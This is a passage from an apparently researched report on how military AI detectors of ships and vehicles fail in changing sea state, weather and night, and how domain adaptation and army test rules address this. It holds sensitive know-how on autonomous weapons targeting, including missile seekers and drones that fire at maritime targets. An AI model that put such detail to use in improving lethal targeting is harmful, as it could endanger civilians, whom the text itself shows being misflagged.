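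Under the Lincoln Laboratory's prescreener rule, a strong wind can hide small boats while large ships remain detectable. In an invented example, the sea has a mean brightness of −24 decibels and a standard deviation of 2 in a light wind, and −14 and 3 in a strong one. With K set at 5, a pixel must be five standard deviations above the mean, so the threshold is −14 decibels in the light wind and +1 in the strong wind. A small boat at −8 decibels exceeds only the first threshold, while a warship at +15 exceeds both. Breaking waves also produce short, strong echoes that the normal distribution does not account for, so false alarms can increase despite the higher threshold.

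Guérin and colleagues note that radar echoes from the sea are strongest when the radar points into the wind, whereas they found steep slopes in sunlight more often on the downwind side. Oil makes the sea surface less rough, and in Cox and Munk's experiment, slicks of used engine oil, diesel and fish oil cut the mean square slope to between a half and a third of its value on clean water. A slick appears dark in a radar image, and its border causes the same problem for a local threshold as the edge of a wood.

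Satellite radar processing works out a ship's position along the satellite's path from the frequency of its echo. The ship's motion changes that frequency and shifts its position in the image. For a satellite 800 km away and moving at 7.5 km per second, a ship approaching at 5 metres per second appears about 530 metres from its true position, to one side of its wake. In a rough sea the ship also rolls and pitches while the radar is forming the image, which smears it. This probably harms the identification of ship types more than detection, since a smeared warship is still bright.

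Strong radar echoes from harbour cranes and buildings can produce faint copies several kilometres away, and a drawback of calm water is that these copies stand out most against its dark surface.

### Sorting satellite errors by sea state

Evaluators can use past weather data, rather than measurements taken at sea, to find out how wind and waves affect a satellite detector. Guérin and colleagues matched each reading with the wind and wave height from ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's past weather. ERA5 gives hourly values on a quarter-degree grid, with points about 28 km apart at the equator. Its wind speeds are typically wrong by about 1 metre per second, and its wave heights by about 0.3 metres compared with buoy measurements. It is accurate enough to separate smooth from rough seas in the open ocean, but its grid is too coarse for a harbour behind a headland.

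The evaluator would also have to separate ships by size, because small boats stay in port in bad weather. Otherwise, the overall detection rate could rise in rough weather even if the detector did worse on both small boats and large ships. For example, a detector might find 60% of 80 small boats and 95% of 20 large ships on a calm day, or 67% overall. If it found 30% of 10 small boats and 90% of 20 large ships in rough weather, its overall rate would be 70%.

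### Cameras on boats, drones and missiles

Most of what a camera close to the water sees on the surface is a reflection of the sky, the shore or other boats, because water reflects more light at shallow angles. According to Cox and Munk, it reflects about 2% of light that arrives from straight above, 6% at 60 degrees from the vertical, and nearly all of it at a grazing angle. When the sun is low, the glint also narrows into a bright strip running towards the sun, and a vessel in that direction may be hard to see.

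The Earth's curvature and waves also hide hulls. From 2 metres above the water, the horizon is about 5 km away, so the lowest 2 metres of a ship at 10 km are hidden. In moderate seas a rubber boat can disappear into a trough for several seconds at a time, so a detector that examines single frames will lose it repeatedly.

The main public benchmark for this view is LaRS, short for Lakes, Rivers and Seas. Žust, Perš and Kristan (2023) labelled its 4,006 video frames pixel by pixel and tagged each for up to 19 scene attributes, including lighting, reflections and surface roughness. They kept all frames from a given video in the same part of the dataset split. They also chose some frames because an earlier network had failed on them, so the scores probably understate how well the software would do on an ordinary voyage.

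Žust and colleagues tested 27 networks, 19 of which divided the picture into water, sky and obstacles. The best of those 19, KNet, found 80.4% of the moving obstacles, and 67.6% of its detections were correct, for an F1 score of 73.4. UNet, an older design, found 70.6%, but only 8.6% of its detections were correct, which means it raised more than ten false alarms for every boat or buoy it found. Its average overlap with the labelled areas was still 90% because most of each picture is water and sky, so a high score per pixel doesn't rule out frequent false alarms.

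Calm water makes ships easier to detect from above, but it can make detection harder from the surface because it acts as a mirror. *The 2nd Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2024* (2023) ran a competition on LaRS scenes. *Impact of Surface Reflections in Maritime Obstacle Detection* (Yalcin and Ekenel, 2024) reports that the organisers saw F1 fall from 80% in moderately reflective scenes to below 40% in highly reflective ones. Reflections may not explain the whole fall, because strong reflections are most common on sheltered inland water, which may also have more moored boats and buildings.

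To isolate the effect of reflections, Yalcin and Ekenel collected 152 photographs of boats with strong reflections and used software to remove the reflections from a copy of each. They tested eight detectors, all trained only on everyday photographs, on both sets. The table gives each detector's mAP, averaged over strict overlap thresholds.

| Detector | With reflections | Reflections painted out | Change |
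|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 23.1 | 31.4 | +8.3 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 28.8 | 38.4 | +9.6 |
| HTC | 31.3 | 39.3 | +8.0 |
| DetectoRS | 45.0 | 46.2 | +1.2 |
| YOLOv3 | 20.8 | 26.8 | +6.0 |
| YOLOF | 24.3 | 33.8 | +9.5 |
| YOLOX | 36.6 | 42.1 | +5.5 |
| Co-DETR | 60.1 | 58.3 | −1.8 |

Much of the harm from reflections comes from badly drawn bounding boxes. At the usual overlap threshold of 0.5, Faster R-CNN found 390 of the 490 boats with reflections and 404 without. At a threshold of 0.75, it found 169 with reflections and 244 without, because many of its boxes extended down to include the reflection. This matters little to a commander who only needs to know that a boat is there, but more for a drone boat that steers by the box or estimates range from the box's height.

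The painting also extended the hull downwards in some pictures, which Yalcin and Ekenel suspect is why Co-DETR, the most precise of the eight detectors, appeared to get worse. They chose pictures by searching for boats with reflections, so the drops are closer to a worst case than to what a detector would typically show.

They then designed a filter for false boxes. For each pixel, it adds up the confidence of all boxes covering it. It then slides each box upwards and discards the box if the total inside increases, since a reflection lies below a real boat. With Co-DETR, false detections fell from 14,120 to 9,228 and correct ones only from 483 to 475. Painting out the reflections had removed 1,687 false detections, against 4,892 for the filter, so most of the boxes the filter discarded probably had other causes. A plain confidence threshold of 0.3 left only 344 false detections but lost 55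 boats, so the filter is mainly useful where missing a boat has very serious consequences.

*4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* (2026) has moved towards equipment that a vessel could carry. Its five competitions include thermal detection for avoiding collisions and a task for small on-board computers. In another, software must match objects in the camera image with markers on a sea chart. This could help identify fixed buoys, much as SAIP used earlier images to discount houses.

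Military tests with published figures are rarer. *The Application of Deep Learning Algorithms to Longwave Infrared Missile Seekers* (Westlake, 2021), a Cranfield University doctoral thesis funded by the missile maker MBDA, deals with missiles that home in on a ship's heat. Westlake had no suitable real images for training, so the training set consisted of 972,000 synthetic images of military ships, with varied seascapes and background clutter. After further changes, the detector, a version of YOLOv3, reached an F-score of 0.945 on real long-wave infrared video with heavy clutter. If precision and detection rate were equal, it would have found about 94 or 95 of every hundred ships and drawn five or six wrong boxes.

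This is much better evidence for synthetic training than a test on more synthetic images would be, and Westlake describes it as a first for military ships in this band. But the frames all come from one video sequence and share much of their weather, sea and scenery, so an average over them cannot show how the detector would do in fog, in a higher sea state or against another coast. There is also little time to correct a detection error, because a missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers 9 km in 30 seconds.

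### The US effort to recognise Chinese warships

After its models failed on unfamiliar terrain in the Philippines and Ukraine, the US military tried to gather images in advance for a possible war over Taiwan. In 2023 it began a large effort to collect pictures of Chinese vessels, according to The Wire China. The Maven team also wanted data for a model to hunt submarines, but found that the hard drives on the Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft were wiped after every mission. *Point, click, destroy* reports that the team obtained such data after some resistance from the Navy, and added hundreds of thousands of other inputs, including boat cameras, port cameras, infrared systems, destroyers, buoys and dhows.

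The images may be less varied than their number suggests. A port camera can take thousands of pictures of one destroyer at one pier, just as the wildlife cameras repeatedly photographed the same bushes. Patrols may also photograph ships mostly in good weather. No public source breaks the collection down by sea state, lighting or range.

The models could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, and the team demonstrated this to General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, in the summer of 2025, according to Bateman and Manson. A demonstration doesn't establish how often the models succeed. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy still falls short of what anyone would want, despite the enormous amount of data.

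Putting the models on drones proved harder still. The team adapted models that had searched satellite images for objects such as tanks, so both the viewpoint and the target changed. Manson describes late deliveries, bureaucratic infighting and the difficulty of fitting the software to many kinds of drone. Some drone companies preferred their own algorithms. A single drop of spray can also disrupt tracking on a vessel with only one camera. More lenses would help, because a drop is unlikely to cover all of them.

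Limited computing power may add to the difficulty. KNet processed about four LaRS frames per second on a data-centre graphics processor. The fastest network processed 73, but its F1 score was almost 12 points lower. A similar trade-off between speed and accuracy applies to a drone with a small computer.

### Whether errors matter less at sea

The military may accept these errors more readily at sea than on land. Manson told Bateman she had heard others argue that everything still in a marked area is essentially hostile once war has begun and merchant ships and small civilian boats have had time to leave. Under this argument, a model only needs to detect that something is there, even if it cannot identify the ship or keep track of it. Kraus mentions one system for which this would matter, an aerial drone that selects and fires at maritime targets.

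The argument is sound as far as its premise holds. If an area contains 20 enemy warships and no other vessels, a detector that finds 90% of all ships marks 18 warships and no civilian vessels. Its false alarms are whitecaps, glint and rocks, and firing at them wastes weapons but does not kill bystanders. If there are also 200 fishing boats in the area, the same detector marks 198 vessels, of which 9% are warships. Telling the types apart would only partly solve this. A classifier that recognises 80% of the warships and mistakes 10% of the fishing boats for warships would flag 16 warships and 20 fishing boats.

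Clearing the area also takes time. A fishing boat travelling at 15 km per hour needs almost seven hours to get from the centre of a square 200 km across to its edge, and its crew must first hear the warning and believe it. Manson points out that a Chinese exercise around Taiwan could conceal the start of an invasion and that the US would struggle to tell the two apart. The war could then begin with the usual traffic still at sea. Boats without fuel, damaged merchant ships and lifeboats might remain even after a long warning.

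The premise also leaves out the attacker's own ships. Manson adds that commanders would have to protect these from their own weapons. A model that only detects "something there" cannot do this. Knowing where friendly ships are would solve part of the problem, but jamming can interrupt their position reports, and jamming is one of the main reasons for giving drones their own recognition software.

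## Adapting models to bad weather and night, 2018 to 2026

Labelled images from a new condition are slow to collect, whether they show Chinese destroyers or tanks in snow, but every flight brings back unlabelled images. Domain adaptation uses these to narrow the mismatch gap without requiring anyone to label them. Its success can be measured by the share of the gap it closes, as with adding a few local labels in satellite images.

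### Changing the training images

The easiest approach, augmentation, changes the labelled images but not the training procedure. Software darkens or blurs each image, adds noise, or adds fog using the haze equation, without moving the bounding boxes. This needs no images from the conditions where the model will be used, but the model only learns to cope with changes that the programmer thought of.

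Image translation trains a network on real images of the new condition so that it can repaint clear photographs in the same style. Engineers then reuse the bounding boxes already drawn on the photographs. *Thermal-Det* (Ranasinghe, Schenck and colleagues, 2026) turned more than a million labelled colour photographs into artificial thermal images this way. The network has to fill in whatever the photograph did not record. A photograph of a parked truck does not show whether its engine is warm, so the artificial image gives the truck whatever heat pattern was common in the network's training data.

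Fourier domain adaptation (FDA), a simpler method, separates the slow variations across an image, which hold overall brightness, colour and haze, from the fast ones, which hold edges and texture. It then replaces the strength of the slow variations in a clear image with their strength in another image, such as a foggy one. The clear scene keeps its outlines and labels but takes on foggy tones.

### Making two conditions indistinguishable

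Adversarial training changes the features, the numbers that a network calculates from an image on the way to its answer. According to VS, Poster and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-UDA*, Chen and colleagues first applied it to object detectors in 2018. The detector processes a labelled image from the training condition and an unlabelled one from the deployment condition. A small extra network, the domain classifier, then guesses from the features which condition each image came from. Training adjusts the classifier to guess better and the detector to make it guess worse. The detector therefore minimises

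L_det − λ · L_dom

where L_det is the ordinary detection loss on the labelled image, L_dom is the classifier's error and λ sets the balance between them. VS and colleagues set λ to 0.1 and used two classifiers, one for the features of the whole image, which reflect style and lighting, and one for those of each candidate object.

If the classifier can only guess at random, the features contain no information it can use to identify the condition. A tank at night may still have different features from a tank by day. Suppose half the daytime patches show vehicles but only a tenth of the night-time patches do. The two sets of features can match overall only if the network gives some empty ground at night the features of a vehicle, which causes false alarms.

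Adversarial training can also target particular nuisance factors. Engineers train extra classifiers to predict altitude, camera angle and weather from the detector's features, and train the detector to produce features that make those predictions fail. The US Army's cold regions laboratory did the opposite, supplying weather readings as an input. Lee and colleagues tested the adversarial method on UAVDT, a set of about 80,000 drone video frames of road traffic. Training against all three factors raised average precision from 45.6 to 48.1. An earlier version of the method reached 48.4 but took 31 hours to train instead of three.

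The gain is about as large as the one from altitude records in the A2I2-Haze smoke images, but it looks fragile. Removing altitude and camera angle without weather lowered the score to 37.9, and removing weather as well raised it by ten points. "Weather" in this test meant only day or night, because there were too few fog images to use. The training and test videos also cover the same conditions, so the experiment does not show how the detector performs in new ones.

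### Self-training

In self-training, a model trained on labelled clear images becomes the teacher and runs on unlabelled images from the new condition. Software keeps the teacher's most confident boxes, for example those above 0.8, and treats them as labels. A student model then trains on these together with the original labelled images, usually after random changes that make the new images harder. In many versions the teacher follows the student slowly:

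θ_teacher ← 0.999 · θ_teacher + 0.001 · θ_student

where θ stands for a model's weights. One bad batch then barely affects the teacher, which goes on to label the next images.

The student trains on the teacher's confident labels, including the wrong ones. Suppose a set of snowy images contains 500 tanks, and the teacher confidently marks 150 of them as tanks, along with 50 dark rocks. A quarter of the new labels are then wrong, and the student may also learn to treat the other 350 tanks as background. Self-training therefore works best where the model was already fairly accurate and an army needs it least.

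Ranasinghe and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using paired cameras. Their teacher model receives a colour image, the kind it was trained on, while the student model receives a thermal image of the same scene. The method helps less in darkness, when the colour camera records little.

### Results in real fog, night, rain and snow

*ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) compared these families on 4,006 images of Swiss roads, with about 1,000 each in fog, night, rain and snow. The task is to assign every pixel to one of 19 classes, such as road, person or truck, and the score is the average intersection over union (IoU). Annotators could label areas that were unreadable in the bad-weather image by consulting a clear image of the same place.

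The networks in the "trained with labels" column learned from labelled ACDC images. All the others in the table learned from labelled images in Cityscapes, a collection of clear daytime street scenes. FDA also used unlabelled ACDC images, and Sakaridis and colleagues found it to be the best of the methods that used neither ACDC labels nor matched images.

| Condition | Unadapted | Adapted with FDA | Trained with labels | Share of gap closed |
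|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 33.5 | 39.5 | 52.2 | 32% |
| Night | 30.1 | 37.1 | 45.4 | 46% |
| Rain | 44.5 | 53.3 | 57.6 | 67% |
| Snow | 40.2 | 46.9 | 56.8 | 40% |
| All four together | 38.0 | 45.7 | 55.3 | 45% |

When all four conditions were combined, six of the eight methods scored lower than the unadapted network. Three of the four purely adversarial methods lowered the score from 38.0 to between 32.7 and 34.6, and the fourth raised it by one point. These methods had adapted well from computer-generated streets to real ones, so success on one kind of shift does not reliably predict success on another.

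Self-training can favor common classes over rare ones. With one such method, CRST, the score for sky rose from 44 to 77 and for buildings from 51 to 68, but the score for trucks fell from 30 to 4 and for buses from 33 to 7. The imbalance is even greater when an army is looking for a few launchers among many trees.

Using a small number of labelled images worked better than any of these methods. With 100 labelled ACDC images, the same type of network scored 47.1, compared with 45.7 for FDA, which used 1,600 unlabelled images. Labelling every pixel took 3.3 hours per image, or about 330 hours for all 100, though drawing boxes around vehicles is far quicker.

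The gap that FDA partly closed reflects differences in camera and location as well as weather, because Cityscapes and ACDC differ in all three. A network trained only on ACDC's labelled snow images scored 59.2 on its fog images, while one trained on Cityscapes scored 45.7. Snow resembles fog only loosely, so much of that advantage probably comes from the shared camera and Swiss roads. The comparison does not include a network trained on labelled clear images from the same routes, which would separate the effect of weather from that of camera and location.

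Dark Zurich is an earlier night-time driving dataset with 201 finely labelled images. GCMA, a method adapted to darkness with Dark Zurich images, scored 42.9 on ACDC's night scenes. RefineNet, the network that GCMA's successor builds on, scored 29.0 without adaptation and 55.5 with labels from all four ACDC conditions. If GCMA uses RefineNet too, adaptation closed about half of the gap between those two scores. GCMA also scored 10 points higher than unadapted RefineNet in snow, which it had not been adapted to, so some of its gain at night again probably has little to do with darkness.

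The choice of network mattered as much as the adaptation method. HRNet was the best of four networks when all of them trained on labelled ACDC images, but the worst when they trained only on Cityscapes. This goes against the pattern in *Accuracy on the Line*, where models that do better on familiar images usually do better on shifted ones. HRNet's scores also give every term of the decomposition: 80.4 on Cityscapes, 35.3 on ACDC after training only on Cityscapes, and 75.0 on ACDC after training there. About 5 points of the 45-point drop were signal loss and 40 were mismatch, though the scenes were not matched. Trained on both collections together, HRNet scored 81.2 on Cityscapes and 74.8 on ACDC, so one network could handle clear and bad weather almost as well as networks trained separately for each.

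### Thermal cameras and military vehicles

VS and colleagues, including researchers from the US Army Research Laboratory, tested adversarial adaptation on the DSIAC images of six military and two civilian vehicles. They trained a detector on labelled visible images and unlabelled thermal ones, then tested how well it found and identified the vehicles in thermal images. They ran the same test on pedestrians in KAIST, a civilian street dataset. The table gives mean average precision (mAP).

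| Test | Unadapted | Adapted | Trained with labels | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSIAC, 1,000 m | 32.2 | 41.9 | 100 | 14% |
| DSIAC, 5,000 m | 0.0 | 1.1 | 26.1 | 4% |
| DSIAC, all ranges | 5.2 | 9.1 | 71.4 | 6% |
| KAIST pedestrians | 9.1 | 24.6 | 43.9 | 45% |

The best adapted detector in the study had an mAP of 9, which is too low to be useful for finding tanks. At 5,000 metres, labels alone would not solve the problem either, because the vehicles cover so few pixels.

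The shares for DSIAC are probably too low. The researchers took every tenth frame from each video and used three quarters of these for training and the rest for testing. A test frame may therefore be almost identical to a training frame from a fraction of a second earlier, which helps to explain the perfect score at 1,000 metres. The paper also describes the labelled model inconsistently, in one place as trained and tested on visible images. If that is right, its score cannot be used as A(T,T) in the calculation. Switching from a visible to a thermal camera also changes the images more than most changes in weather do, so the results are weak evidence of how well a thermal detector would adapt from summer to winter.

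Large pretrained models have an advantage even before they are adapted. Open-vocabulary detectors learn from huge collections of captioned photographs and look for whatever object a user names. Ranasinghe and colleagues tested several on thermal images without giving them thermal labels. On FLIR-Aligned, a set of street scenes, Grounding DINO had an average precision of 33.7 and LLMDet 35.9. Thermal-Det, which added the artificial thermal images and the paired-camera teacher, reached 37.2. On a harder set, FLIR-V2, Grounding DINO scored 8.1 and Thermal-Det 9.6.

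The averages combine very different results for different objects. For people in FLIR-V2, Thermal-Det scored 36.6, against 51.2 for a Grounding DINO that had trained with thermal labels. For medium-sized people, the two were much closer, at 78.3 and 83.6. The score for motorcycles, which were mostly small in these images, was 0.6. Pretraining on photographs can therefore replace many thermal labels when an object is common and reasonably large, but a howitzer at several kilometres does not meet those conditions. The benchmarks are civilian, and the results do not separate fog or snow from clear weather.

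### Averaging two detectors

Further training on a small set of thermal images can make a pretrained detector more accurate on similar images and less able to cope with others. Medeiros, Belal and colleagues (2025), in *WiSE-OD*, tried to keep both strengths by averaging the weights of two versions of the same network:

θ = (1 − λ) · θ_visible + λ · θ_infrared

Here θ_visible is a detector trained on everyday colour photographs, θ_infrared is the same detector after further training on infrared images, and λ is 0.5 by default. The averaging happens once, requires no further training, and does not slow the detector. In a second variant, both detectors are trained on infrared images, but in one of them this training changes only the detection head, the final layers that produce the boxes and classes.

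The table gives average precision for Faster R-CNN on pedestrians in infrared surveillance images from LLVIP. The last four columns show results on images distorted by software at the strongest setting, and the average covers 14 kinds of distortion.

| Detector | Clean | Snow | Fog | Low contrast | Average, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour photographs only | 71.2 | 33.7 | 59.6 | 47.5 | 41.0 |
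| All layers trained on infrared | 93.7 | 13.5 | 50.9 | 0.0 | 56.4 |
| Only the head trained on infrared | 91.8 | 69.9 | 87.1 | 51.5 | 71.0 |
| Average of colour and infrared | 96.1 | 66.0 | 84.5 | 10.6 | 75.1 |
| Average of two infrared versions | 96.2 | 65.3 | 88.2 | 14.3 | 75.8 |

Averaging raised the score on clean images by over two points and multiplied the score in simulated snow by almost five. Training only the head, which leaves the layers trained on everyday photographs unchanged, did slightly better in snow. Leaving those layers unchanged had also helped with the Swedish cars. Much of the failure in snow therefore came from retraining those layers on a narrow set of images.

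Low contrast is the most worrying distortion for military use, because contrast also vanishes near a thermal crossover. The averaged detector scored 10.6 on low-contrast images, far below the colour detector used in the average. Reducing λ to 0.2 raised this to 50.6 and lowered the score on clean images by about two points, but a user would have to know beforehand which distortion to expect.

The simulated snow is also unrealistic. Medeiros and colleagues borrowed the distortions from tests on colour photographs and drew white flakes on images in which bright means warm, so the snow appears hot. On a second dataset, filmed from a car, averaging raised the score in milder simulated snow only from 7.9 to 13.9. The study did not test a detector trained on snowy infrared images, so we don't know how much of the gap averaging closes.

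### Updating a model during use

All these methods finish before the model goes into service. Test-time adaptation continues afterwards, using the unlabelled images that the model is receiving. The best-known method comes from Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*. It needs neither labels nor the original training images, and it tries to reduce the entropy of the model's predictions:

H = −Σ p_c · log p_c

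where p_c is the probability that the model gives to class c. Entropy is high when the model is undecided and zero when it puts all its probability on one class. Wang and colleagues chose it because confident predictions are, on the whole, more often correct.

Tent changes less than 1% of the model's parameters. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale each feature x in two steps:

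x̄ = (x − μ) / σ, then x′ = γ · x̄ + β

The mean μ and standard deviation σ normally come from the training images. Tent recalculates them from the current batch of images, then adjusts γ and β to lower the entropy while keeping all other weights fixed.

A hypothetical detector that uses only brightness illustrates a single update. Brightness in its training images had a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. At dusk, a batch of four patches has brightness values of 73, 65, 55 and 47. With γ at 1, β at 0 and the training mean and standard deviation, even the brightest patch has a normalized value x̄ of −1.35, which gives it a 21% probability of being a vehicle. The update replaces the training statistics with the batch's own mean of 60 and standard deviation of about 10. The values of x̄ become 1.3, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.3, and the two brightest patches get probabilities of 79% and 62%.

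Tent then calculates how the average entropy would change with γ and β, and moves each a small step downhill:

γ ← γ − η · ∂H/∂γ, β ← β − η · ∂H/∂β

With a step size η of 1, much larger than is used in practice, γ rises to 1.17 and β stays at 0 because the batch is symmetrical. The same two patches would now get 82% and 64%, and their average entropy would fall from 0.59 to 0.56. Tent makes its predictions before this step, so the new γ and β first affect the next batch.

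On small photographs with the strongest software-generated distortions, Tent cut the error rate from 40.8% to 14.3%. Recalculating the normalization mean and standard deviation (μ and σ) without changing the learned scale and shift (γ and β) cut it to 17.3%, almost nine tenths of the full improvement. When a network trained on computer-game street scenes was tested on real ones, recalculation alone raised the average IoU from 28.8 to 31.4, and both steps together raised it to 35.8.

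### Small batches, skewed mixtures and confident errors

This method can fail when no vehicle is present, because nothing in the calculation depends on whether any of the four patches shows one. If all four show bare ground at dusk, normalisation still scores the two brightest as likely vehicles, and the entropy step raises the detector's confidence that they are. A drone crossing 20 kilometres of empty forest would feed its detector almost entirely patches without vehicles.

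If the batch holds only one patch, its brightness equals the batch mean, so x̄ is 0 whatever the patch shows. Real networks can compute many values from one image, and Wang and colleagues did adapt the street network, which makes a prediction for each pixel, to a single image. To classify whole images, they used batches of 64 or 128. But 64 consecutive video frames cover about two seconds and show nearly the same scene, so they are closer to a batch of one than 64 unrelated images would be. Wang and colleagues shuffled their test images, so they avoided this problem when testing Tent.

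Confident errors are harder to repair. Entropy also reaches zero if the model labels everything a vehicle with complete certainty. When Wang and colleagues moved a network from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, adaptation raised its error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%. Methods that also trained on the original labelled images reduced the error to 45.5% or less on the same task. Tent did not improve results on two further test sets whose images differed from the training images in natural but unknown ways. Such differences may resemble those in a new theatre more closely than added noise does.

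Later methods restrain the updates in several ways. EATA skips images with high entropy and those that add little new information, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023). SAR looks for weights at which small changes barely alter the entropy, so that one bad batch does less damage. MEMO makes several altered copies of an image and minimises the entropy of their average prediction, so it doesn't need a batch of different images. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) describes STAMP, which keeps a stable memory of earlier samples and weights them differently in the update. A memory that holds images of both empty ground and vehicles could help a drone over the forest. None of these methods reliably catches low-entropy errors, which look the same as good examples to learn from.

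### When the deployed model is no longer the tested one

A test score applies only to the weights that were tested, and Wang and colleagues write that Tent "yields a new model with every update". With batches of 64 frames at 30 frames per second, a one-hour flight produces almost 1,700 versions. Two drones that take off with the same tested model and fly over different ground will land with different models. If one of them mistakes a tractor for a tank, investigators can reproduce the error only if the drone stored its weights or the images that led to them. An opponent who knows about the updates could also try to use decoys to influence them.

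Changing only a small part of the network can still cause large errors. A large enough change in β alone would make the invented detector label every patch as a vehicle.

The simplest solution is to adapt models only before deployment. Engineers collect unlabelled images from the new condition, adapt a copy of the model, test it on a smaller labelled set and release it as a frozen, numbered version. FDA, self-training and weight averaging all fit this routine, and the test would catch a method that makes the model worse, as most did on ACDC. This delays the update, but judging by the overnight retraining for Ukraine, the delay need not exceed a day or two. An army could also prepare frozen versions for snow, fog and night in advance, but where labels exist, a single model trained on all conditions may be better and easier to certify. On ACDC, one HRNet trained on all four conditions scored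 75.0, while four specialist models, each used in its own condition, scored 70.9 together.

Rollback allows the model to be updated during use but keeps the tested version on board in case the updated one deteriorates. Deterioration is hard to detect without labels. Falling entropy is a weak signal, because in Wang and colleagues' tests the change in entropy had a rank correlation of only 0.22 with the change in the loss on the true labels. On ACDC, Sakaridis and colleagues found that using confidence scores to flag unreadable areas generally gave a worse result than claiming full confidence everywhere. Another method, AETTA, estimates accuracy by switching off random parts of the network and counting how often the answers change, but a model that is consistently wrong would still score well. Testing the model on labelled images stored on the drone can show whether it has forgotten old conditions,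 but not whether it is failing in new ones.

A stricter form of rollback returns to the tested weights after every image. The model's output then depends only on the current image and a fixed update rule, so evaluators can test the weights and the rule together, much as they would test a frozen model. Wang and colleagues' single-image experiment did this and reached an IoU of 36.4, slightly above the 35.8 from adapting to the whole set. It took ten rounds of updates per image, which may be too slow for a small drone. A confident error can still grow within those ten rounds, but it cannot carry over into the next image.

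## Test centres, field campaigns and the coverage of conditions

Freezing a model before release gives evaluators a fixed product to test, but they still need images from the conditions in which soldiers will use it. Armies already own test ranges in deserts, snow and jungle, which they set up mainly to find out whether equipment survives there rather than whether a detector recognises a tank.

### Desert, cold and tropic ranges

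The US Army runs its natural-environment tests from Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. According to ATEC, the Army's test command, the proving ground has a desert centre at Yuma, an arctic centre at Fort Greely in Alaska, and a tropic centre with sites in Hawaii, Panama and Suriname. The Army's *Military Asset List* (2015) also lists Honduras as a tropic site and uses the Alaskan centre's older name, the Cold Regions Test Center. The Army has tested its new tracked carrier, the Armored Multi-Purpose Vehicle, at all three centres, according to the Army's *Combat vehicle testing at Yuma Proving Ground essential to Army continuous transformation*.

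Much of the testing at these centres concerns wear. Henderson (2026), in *Equipment vs. the environment*, describes a tropical site where programme managers test how well equipment resists moisture and corrosion. Detector developers could photograph vehicles at the same centres, and the Army's cold regions laboratory has already collected thermal images in Arizona and Panama. But each centre offers only part of the range of conditions. Yuma allows 360 flying days a year, which suits a tight schedule, but fog and low cloud are probably rare there, so a detector tested only at Yuma would be tested mostly in clear air.

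Field trials depend on natural weather, which can't be scheduled. The U.S. Army's *All-Range Tactical Clothing system tested at Yuma Test Center* reports that the Army moved a trial of cold-weather clothing to a climatic chamber at Yuma when spring came early to Alaska. The clothing is for temperatures from 7 °C down to −54 °C. A chamber can produce the cold but not a snowy forest with vehicles in it, so the developers of a detector would probably have had to wait for the next winter.

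Sweden has a comparable range at Vidsel, near the Arctic Circle. Norway hosts NATO's centre for cold-weather operations, which mainly develops training and doctrine.

### Climatic categories

Army Regulation 70-38 sets the climates that US Army equipment must withstand. *Applied Climatology Guidance for Development of Army Materiel for World Wide Use*, by Ryerson, Page and colleagues, traces such rules to a team of climatologists, foresters and geographers formed in 1942. A 1952 regulation covered blowing snow, sand and dust as well as temperature. The first edition of 70-38, issued in 1969, concentrated on temperature and its daily cycle in eight climatic types, because engineers could easily reproduce these conditions in a test chamber. The 1979 edition kept this approach and remained in force for decades.

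Ryerson and colleagues objected that a daily temperature cycle does not fully describe any real place. In 2008 they helped draft a replacement that divided the world into 19 operating environments and listed 22 factors for each, including fog, snow cover, soil and vegetation. Tundra, for example, has extreme lows of −53 °C, persistent snow cover, and 32 days a year of fog, ice fog or whiteout. Its vegetation is grass, sedges and brush. The current edition, the U.S. Army's *Research, Development, Test and Evaluation of Materiel for Worldwide Use* (2020), also covers climate and terrain.

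The 2008 scheme treats places in the same operating environment as analogues, so the Army can test at a convenient range instead of a distant one. This is reasonable for an engine, but a detector is also affected by buildings and other man-made features, most of which the scheme leaves out. When Deng and colleagues moved a network between Potsdam and Vaihingen, both in temperate Germany, it lost more than half of its accuracy on cars.

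The draft also rates risk by multiplying how likely a factor is in a region by how vulnerable a class of equipment is to it. A score of 20 to 25 counts as high. For example, persistent snow in the tundra might rate 5 for likelihood and a detector trained without images of snow might rate 5 for vulnerability, which gives 25. However, the scheme gives one rating to a whole class, such as small arms, and two detectors with identical cameras and computers can differ greatly in vulnerability because they were trained on different images.

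The US Department of Defense's *Environmental Engineering Considerations and Laboratory Tests* (MIL-STD-810H) describes how to match laboratory tests to the stresses that equipment will meet in service. Its Method 501.7, *High Temperature*, gives daily cycles for category A2 (basic hot) and the drier A1, in which the air reaches 49 °C. Method 502.7, *Low Temperature*, does the same for cold, down to −51 °C in the most severe category. NATO's counterpart, STANAG 4370, also covers environmental effects on equipment.

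A cold-chamber test can show that a drone's battery holds its charge, its lens does not crack and its computer starts. A detector could pass this test while analysing stored pictures of the Iraqi desert, because the chamber changes the temperature of the processor but not the content of the image. Fresh snow at −1 °C has little effect on the electronics but transforms every picture. Cold tests and tests of detection in winter scenes overlap only where cold degrades the image itself, for instance through ice on the lens or a thermal camera that drifts out of calibration.

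### What the test rules require

The most specific US rule on testing military AI in realistic use is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on 9 December 2024. It mainly covers supervised learning, the usual way to train a detector, and for now excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning.

The manual requires testers to keep an independent dataset that the developers never see. It must share no instances with the training data, and it must include both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of image to show whether the model is robust to "diverse and changing operational and environmental conditions". Test plans must describe how well the data cover the expected conditions. Testers must also define the whole space in which the system will operate and gather evidence across it.

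The manual does not list terrains, seasons or weathers, or set a minimum number of trials. A list written for drones over land would not suit a missile seeker at sea, but without set requirements a programme can define its conditions narrowly and then report that it covered them. General guidance only partly closes this gap. The Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition* tells planners to stress a system to at least the limits of its mission profile, which describes how forces will use it. If the profile covers only desert, planners do not have to test the system in snow.

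The independent dataset may also consist entirely of synthetic images, as long as the plan states which data are synthetic. A programme could therefore meet the wording of the rule using only synthetic images of snow, which are doubtful evidence of how a system performs in a real winter.

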